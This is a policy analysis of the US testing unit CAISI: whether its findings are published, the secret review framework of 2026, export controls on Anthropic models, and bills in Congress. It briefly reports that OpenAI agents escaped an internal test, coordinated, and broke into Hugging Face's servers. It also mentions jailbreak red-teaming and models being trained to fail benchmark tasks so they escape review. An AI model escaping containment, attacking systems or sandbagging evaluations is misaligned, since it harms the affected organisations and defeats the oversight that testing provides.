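CAISI's findings about a model can reach the developer, other federal agencies and the public. The public may read them in a CAISI report or in what the developer publishes. A developer needs the exact prompt that got past its safeguards to fix them. Officials who protect power grids need to know which attacks have become easier. Most other people want to know how dangerous the model is and how thoroughly CAISI tested it, and don't need the prompt.

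Developers and agencies seem to have received findings throughout. The public got full technical reports in 2024 and mostly the companies' own descriptions in 2025. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models, although CAISI has published some since.

| Period | The developer | Other agencies | The public, from the testers | The public, from the developer |
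| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Initial findings before release | Specialists from four agencies helped with o1 | Two joint reports with scores and margins of error | Brief mentions in system cards |
| 2025 to May 2026 | Reports of security flaws | Taskforce members could join in tests | Reports on Chinese models, and a short notice about work with OpenAI and Anthropic | Blog posts and system cards, some with findings but no scores |
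| Since June 2026 | No reported change | Reportedly continuing | Reports on Chinese models, and guidance on methods | No CAISI results beside the other outside ability tests of GPT-6 Astra |

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. If so, US AISI published its 2024 reports by choice, presumably with the companies' consent, and its successor could stop publishing results without breaking any promise.

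### May and June 2026

The first sign of a change came when the Commerce Department took down its 5 May announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The page was gone by 11 May, Rozen reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link led to an error message and later to CAISI's own website. Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

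The removal could have been ordinary housekeeping, and it hid little because news outlets had already reported the agreements. But in December, NIST's list of the unit's news had no entry for the agreements either, and nothing between the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, and the July assessment of GLM-5.2.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the separate voluntary review of frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the treasury secretary, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design the review. They had to create a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced hacking abilities and a framework through which developers could offer their models to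 the government.

The order does not mention CAISI. It requires the three officials to consult the commerce secretary, through NIST's director, while they design the review. The NSA director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the cybersecurity agency and defense officials. The order does not require the NSA director to consult Commerce or NIST on that decision, although Commerce has the most experience of any department in testing unreleased models.

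This partly follows from how the administration had already divided the work. NIST describes the unit's mission as leading "unclassified evaluations" and coordinating with defense and intelligence agencies on the rest. The order also covers only hacking, so CAISI keeps its work on biology and chemistry.

Trump's order tells officials to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and has no provision for telling the public. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, takes this to mean that the NSA director decides when sharing is appropriate, but the wording is ambiguous. The next sentence gives the director "such a determination", which could cover sharing or only the choice of models. Under either reading, the order does not forbid CAISI to publish its own unclassified work.

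On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had separately told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue to test models internally and work with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story.

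The administration was apparently divided over the order. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed it gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and said numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

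Gizmodo describes the halt as a pause, while Hsiao (2026) writes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that officials told the unit to stop publishing. The difference matters because a pause tied to the order should have ended once officials finished the framework in August. But the two articles probably rest on the same reporting, so they aren't independent evidence, and nobody has published the instruction itself.

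Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. The Office of Senator Ted Budd published the letter four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd (2026) did not oppose the NSA's new role; he called the agency's expertise "critical" and wanted it to work alongside CAISI. He asked only that the administration let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which leaves room for classified results.

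### What CAISI has published since

In November ABC News reported that the unit "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad. CAISI dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 8 July, a month after the reported halt, and NIST released it on 17 July. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI followed on 23 July. NIST's list of the unit's news also includes:

- a later item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 14 August
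- practices for preparing for and responding to incidents while training and evaluating models, published under the unit's autumn name
- the draft guide to measuring uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027

None of these is a report on an American model that CAISI tested before release. It therefore seems that the halt covers only some subjects or that officials relaxed it within weeks. Someone may also now have to approve each report. The GLM-5.2 report was released nine days after the date on it, which is as consistent with an ordinary delay as with an approval step.

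The halt may not have changed much in practice. CAISI had published nothing detailed about a pre-release test of an American model since December 2024, when it was still US AISI. In June 2026 the public mainly lost the chance that CAISI would publish such details again, just as the models were becoming much more dangerous.

CAISI's reports on Chinese models include some information about American ones, which it uses for comparison. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, gives the results of leading models at turning known browser flaws into attacks. Readers can therefore learn how well some American models hack, but only if a Chinese company has released a model to compare them with. The reports don't cover unreleased models or how well American safeguards held in tests before release.

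System cards are now a less certain way for the public to learn what CAISI found. Until June, a developer could publish CAISI's findings even if CAISI did not. Nothing in the press accounts suggests that officials have forbidden this, but a developer can't lawfully publish a result from a classified test without permission. In that case, a reader of the system card can't tell whether the company left out a finding by choice.

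### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that an official confirmed this to reporters on 3 August but did not say how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. Anthropic had been invited to a White House meeting about the tests the next day. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

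The framework is not classified, but Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the document, quotes an official who told Axios that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that officials had shown the framework to a select group of technology companies and had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

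CAISI's part in the framework is therefore unknown. NIST should have had a consulting role in the design, as the order required, but the text might give CAISI half the testing or none of it. In June, the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead and that the cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff. If so, officials may have needed CAISI's testers more than the order suggests. The center also asked what would happen if the 30 days ran out before testers had finished, or if they disagreed with the developer. The order covers neither case, and its only relevant rule is that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

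On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and asked which companies were taking part, on what terms, and under what legal authority. It sued on 1 September. The defendants are the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. The group asked the court to speed up the case because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the review would soon be out of date.

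Kratsios's office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wondered whether "mostly blank pages *are* the policy". He learned little from them except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Later in September the two sides reached an agreement in the case. By early November, however, Cairncross's office had written to Protect Democracy declining to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A judge can still review whether an agency has a lawful reason to withhold a record. But the law exempts confidential business information and internal discussions as well as classified material, so the framework may still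 not be released even though it is unclassified.

### Could the results help attackers?

The case for secrecy is strongest for findings that could directly help someone do harm, such as a working jailbreak, the steps of a hacking attack or a correct answer about a pathogen. UK AISI withheld its biology results in 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. Even a score alone can be of some use to a criminal choosing which model to try or a foreign spy deciding which unreleased model to steal. Budd, who wants more results published, accepts that adversaries may try to steal American technology.

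Publishing results may still help defenders more than attackers. Someone who reads GPT-5.5's success rate on UK AISI's hacking tasks does not learn how to solve them. A capable attacker can also find out what a public model does by using it for an afternoon, while a hospital's IT staff probably don't have time to do this. Budd makes this argument about DeepSeek, saying that businesses could avoid its security flaws because CAISI had described them.

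The administration's own practice also weakens the argument. Six weeks after the reported halt, CAISI and UK AISI published their warning about Kimi K3's hacking ability and weak safeguards, even though Moonshot planned to release the weights. That warning was probably more useful to a criminal than one about an American model would have been, because the developer of an American model can filter requests and ban accounts.

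A defender of the policy could reply that an American company can fix a flaw quietly, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a public warning is the only protection. This is a good reason to keep an unrepaired jailbreak secret for a few weeks, but not to withhold results on a model's overall hacking ability, which the company cannot patch and other companies need to prepare for.

### What results reveal about the government

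Publishing a result also reveals information about the tester. Specialists with security clearances may write test questions that contain secret facts about weapons. A list of the attacks the NSA tests for would show a foreign intelligence service what American officials worry about and, by omission, what they may have overlooked.

Developers could exploit the same information. Suppose a model counted as "covered" once it solved 60% of a known set of tasks. A company that wanted to avoid a 30-day review could stop improving its model at 58%, or train it to fail a few of the tasks. Scale AI kept the questions in its chemistry benchmark private for a similar reason.

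These are good reasons to protect the tasks and perhaps the threshold, but they don't explain why officials withhold the procedure. Publishing a rule on how long a review lasts, for example, would reveal little to foreign spies about the NSA's methods. Protect Democracy wants the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of the participants, and the criteria by which "trusted partners" get early access to a model. It says it is not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

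Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The 2024 report on o1 gives two different scores for the same set of hacking tasks, and any reader can notice the discrepancy and work out which score is more likely to be correct. Nobody outside the government could check a classified result this way. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors.

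The federation proposes assigning the checking to research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that already work for the Defense Department on secure premises. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. Since these centers take no money from AI developers, they have no stake in whether a model counts as covered.

This would provide a second opinion while keeping secrets among people with security clearances. However, the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the centers would be checking part of their main customer. The federation also admits that another step would take time and resources, and the order allows only 30 days for access. The public would learn no more about the results than it does now, although it might trust them more.

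Outsiders can also help analyze AI failures. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on a message board and some 700 had joined the attack. Protect Democracy argues that people now working to prevent a repeat cannot know whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure, so they may be duplicating its work or leaving a gap that they assume officials have filled.

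### Do companies share more in confidence?

A company that shares an unreleased model is trusting officials with its most valuable product, and because the system is voluntary, it can stop sharing. The order therefore provides for suitable terms for developers on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. They will presumably answer more freely if rivals and journalists never see the answers.

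Congress has accepted similar reasoning for other security information. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share details of cyber threats. The White House relied on that law for Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that it launched in July 2026 under the same order. A senior official said that without the law's renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". The public record of testing is also consistent with this view, because developers gave the institutes deeper access in 2025, when the institutes were publishing less about it. But by then the companies had more dangerous models to check and had worked with the testers for longer, so the reduced publicity may have had nothing to do with the deeper access.

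Developers' own conduct is more direct evidence that they can tolerate publicity. Anthropic let the institutes test Sonnet in 2024, and the institutes published jailbreak results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic kept cooperating and gave them more access the next year. In early June 2026, about a week before the reported halt, OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. Companies also sometimes publish detailed accounts of their own failures, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in, though it had little choice about admitting that one.

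Confidentiality also depends on the government's security. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A company might reasonably worry more about such an attack than about published scores.

The need to protect a company's secrets also doesn't explain why the government keeps its own rules from the public. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favors the large companies that have seen the framework. They can plan a release around the review, while a smaller developer has to guess what officials will ask for. The advantage may be modest for now. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the framework as covering models whose code is not public, so many open-source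 developers may never have to go through it. But the companies and hospitals that want early access as trusted partners also don't know how to qualify.

### Publishing part of the results

Many critics of the secrecy do not want everything published. On 9 September, 28 organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, wrote to Trump. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped lead, they accept that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but ask for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also point out that Congress is trying to write its own rules for frontier models and should know what the administration already does.

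The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and the cybersecurity agency on criteria for trusted partners, then publish the criteria. This would give NIST a public task in a process where it now has only a consulting role.

Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the framework to bank regulation, where people outside a bank need to understand how the government defines a violation. American banking rules are public, but examiners' reports on individual banks are generally confidential, partly because a bad report could start a run on the bank. By this standard, the government should release the framework but could keep many of the test results confidential.

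A company attacked with the help of an AI model has no government protection comparable to deposit insurance, so it has more reason than a bank depositor to want the test results themselves. A summary as short and vague as the GPT-5.5 system card's account of CAISI's biology tests would not be enough for such a company.

The same card shows that testers can disclose more without giving away their methods. UK AISI let OpenAI publish success rates and margins of error for the institute's hacking tasks, many of which are private. CAISI could likewise state which version of a model it tested, for how long and with which safeguards, and give scores beside those of earlier models. It could leave out prompts, working attacks and anything that draws on classified knowledge. If it found a flaw, it could wait until the flaw was fixed before publishing the finding, as the companies did with most of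 the flaws they described in 2025.

Delay would not settle every case. Testers might find before a release that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon, and the developer might disagree and release it anyway. Publishing the finding would warn the public and put pressure on the company, but it would also tell would-be attackers which model to use. The public terms of the agreements and the order do not require anyone to decide in advance whether the benefits of publishing outweigh that risk.

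## Independence and influence

CAISI is independent of the companies if it can report a bad result without losing something it needs, such as access to models. It is independent of politics if officials can't make it change or suppress a finding, or avoid a subject. It has influence if anyone with power acts on what it finds. A university laboratory could have both kinds of independence but no influence.

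These aims can conflict. Developers show unreleased models to testers they trust, so CAISI could lose the access that makes its findings useful if its relationship with the companies became less friendly. Officials can pressure a reluctant company, as they did with Meta, but CAISI then depends on those officials. Distance from the White House may protect CAISI's findings, but it also makes it easier for the White House to make decisions without them.

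### Ties to the companies

CAISI needs the companies to give it access to their models, so it has a reason not to embarrass them. There is no public sign that it has softened a finding as a result, and the blunt 2024 report on Sonnet's safeguards is some evidence that it did not do so then. But outsiders cannot check the tests it has run since then without publishing the results.

Some of its staff also came from the laboratories. Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, used to work at OpenAI. Collin Burns, who was briefly its director in April 2026, had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. Former employees may share the laboratories' assumptions, have friends there or hope to go back. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests, such as shareholdings, but it does not cover friendships.

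The usual defense of hiring from AI companies is that people learn to test models there. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and it would probably have less if it refused to hire from the companies it tests. Former employees may also know better than most where a company's own tests are weak.

### Who pays

Public figures for CAISI's budget show no money from developers, but they differ on its size. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026 put the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer put it at about $15 million in July and wrote that UK AISI had almost six times as much.

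The difference comes from a loan. Congress appropriated $10 million for the year, and CAISI also borrowed $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies renew their technology. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, which adds $5 million to each. The two ratios agree fairly well, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The $10 million figure better reflects what CAISI can count on, because the loan will run out and agencies normally have to repay at least part of such loans.

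Developers help in other ways. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research, along with staff to work beside the evaluators. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6.

Computing is probably the most important of these contributions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip for an automated search for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that search would have cost about $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation. CAISI can hardly match such tests from its own budget. If it runs them on a developer's computers instead, the developer can decide how much testing it does, even though no money changes hands.

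### The directors of 2026

Burns lost the director's job within days, though accounts differ on how. According to Transformer, the White House removed him on his fourth day. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

The Commerce Department's version was milder. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported that Burns was still onboarding when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction".

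Observers attributed the director's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, according to Transformer. The timing also suggests this, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. If the observers were right, officials made independence from one company a condition of the job for political reasons. A director who had just left a developer would have had a real conflict of interest in judging its models and its rivals', but the department does not seem to have given that reason.

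The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, as director. He resigned after three months, and the department confirmed his resignation to Axios on 20 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an official as saying that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though in April a spokesman had presented Fall simply as the next director.

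Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, also took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November. Because Raman also runs a large agency, he presumably has less time than a full-time director to press CAISI's findings on other officials.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems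 with the Commerce Department and wanted CAISI's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not name the office, and it is unclear whether this was the same arrangement or whether the three officials had moved. CAISI is not legally independent, although the story calls it "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. It has always answered to NIST and, above NIST, to a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss.

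Critics fear that the White House could politicize decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. On this view, CAISI could also lose its independence from the companies under political control, since a developer that can't persuade the testers could go to the president's staff. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

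There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding. The fear that findings will be withheld has more support, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its reviews of models. At the time, its staff still reported to Commerce in the ordinary way, and the White House had already removed a director. CAISI's position within Commerce had therefore given it little protection even before the autumn.

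Others argue that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The example of UK AISI partly supports this. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has. The White House also seemed to need technical help. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross's head of policy was about to leave, which would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

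The British comparison is limited, though, because UK AISI was publishing detailed findings about American models in 2026, which gave outsiders some way to notice if closeness to the prime minister was distorting its work. Outsiders have no such check on CAISI's tests of American models. Moving three people might also give the White House better advice but leave a small unit short of leaders.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

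Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the hardest case to reconcile with the view that CAISI's findings have influence. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for selected partners working on cyber defense. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026 and took them offline on 12 June because of the Commerce Department's export-control order.

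Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, UK AISI and others had red-teamed the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. The statement does not name CAISI, but CAISI had apparently tested the model by the time it went offline.

The order came after Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June with concerns that the models could be jailbroken, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

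Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but CyberScoop also judged, in *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, that what Amazon described was not cutting-edge. A comparison with reference models, the method US AISI had used since 2024, would have raised the same doubt within a day or two. It isn't known whether anyone asked CAISI for such a comparison before Lutnick signed the order.

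Administration officials gave reasons for the export controls that had little to do with test results. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another blamed the company's unwillingness to address the problem and said that officials had lost trust in it. The administration had threatened export controls earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to a Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue Amazon raised, and said it had not needed a threat to withdraw the organization's access.

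Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Axios did not report which office approved it. If the claim is true, the government reversed itself within three days.

Lutnick signed the letter, but Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Transformer also cites Politico's list of the officials involved in the first discussions, which includes the head of export controls at Commerce but not Fall. Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday.

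CAISI had a clearer role in ending the restrictions. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. When the department lifted the controls, Lutnick wrote that it had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

CAISI's tests probably helped get the controls lifted, since they gave Lutnick a technical reason to change course. But Bessent and Wiles were already pressing his department to reopen access, so he might have lifted them anyway. CAISI has not published its results, and the phrase "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic, which benefited from the decision. If that description is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that its own department had treated as inadequate. Anthropic does not say when CAISI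 reached that view, so officials may have ignored it on 12 June or not yet had it.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He argued that companies need clear and consistent rules. Testers need them too, because test results can't settle a decision if nobody has said in advance what result would justify a ban.

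### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar but quieter process. On 24 June, Lutnick told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices had asked OpenAI to offer the model only to partners the government approved. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

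A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. The judgment may have come from CAISI, or officials may have based it on OpenAI's own demonstrations and results. In its system card, OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability below its highest risk level and wrote that the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets by itself.

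OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. CAISI then ran further tests, and the company's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". A White House official denied this in the same story, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The wide release followed on 9 July.

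The denial is right about the law, because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing, but it doesn't describe what happened very well. OpenAI had said that a staggered release was not its preferred way to launch a model, but it had just watched the Commerce Department force a rival's models off the market, which made a request from the White House difficult to refuse.

CAISI's strongest claim to influence is the GPT-5.6 case, because it tested the model between the restriction and the wide release. In July, Transformer nevertheless described CAISI's part in both cases as peripheral. CAISI influenced the release if a worse result would have led to a different decision, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it would have. Altman had hoped in June to release the model widely a couple of weeks after the limited launch, and he did so after 13 days. The release may have depended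 on CAISI's work, or the work may have fitted into a delay that both sides had already agreed on.

### Bills to give CAISI a legal basis

Congress could settle some of this by writing CAISI's duties into law. None of the bills that would do so appears to have passed by early December 2026. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

The AI Security and Innovation Act got the furthest of the bills Transformer describes. The House Science Committee debated and amended it in the last week of June. It would write CAISI's current work into law and authorize $20 million a year, the most that a House spending ceiling allowed. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI needs more powers and whether it should leave NIST.

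A legal basis would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI unilaterally, and might make it easier to recruit people who want a stable job. It would do less to prevent events like those of 2026, because the president's staff could still remove a director or stop a report unless the law also protected the director's term or required publication. Transformer's account of the bill mentions neither provision.

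The Great American AI Act is more ambitious. As of July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published it only as a discussion draft. It would authorize $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and oversee private organizations that audit AI models. Frontier developers would have to use a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice.

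This would make CAISI less dependent on the companies, because CAISI would have legal authority over the auditors and enough money to buy much more of its own computing power. The president would still control CAISI. The draft had also met opposition because most Democrats considered its provision to override state AI laws too broad, and its sponsors were trying to pass parts of the draft separately.

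Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, drew attention after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Kelley reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September, with new language on keeping models contained (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense department because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and supercomputers, but it also has a computing agreement with AI companies. The Defense Department is in a legal fight with Anthropic, so it would be poorly placed to judge the company's models. All three departments answer to the president, as Commerce does, so a move would change which interests influence CAISI more than it would change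 CAISI's independence from political direction.

Congress used to also have the option of creating an agency whose leaders the president could not dismiss at will. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened this option. One of them, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

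The federation's proposal, which Siegel Singh co-wrote, would have Congress set up a clearinghouse to accredit private auditors and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would pay fees but could not choose their auditors. CAISI, by contrast, takes no fees and needs the developer's permission to begin an evaluation. The government would still oversee the clearinghouse, so a president who wanted to protect a favored company could try to influence which auditors it accredited.
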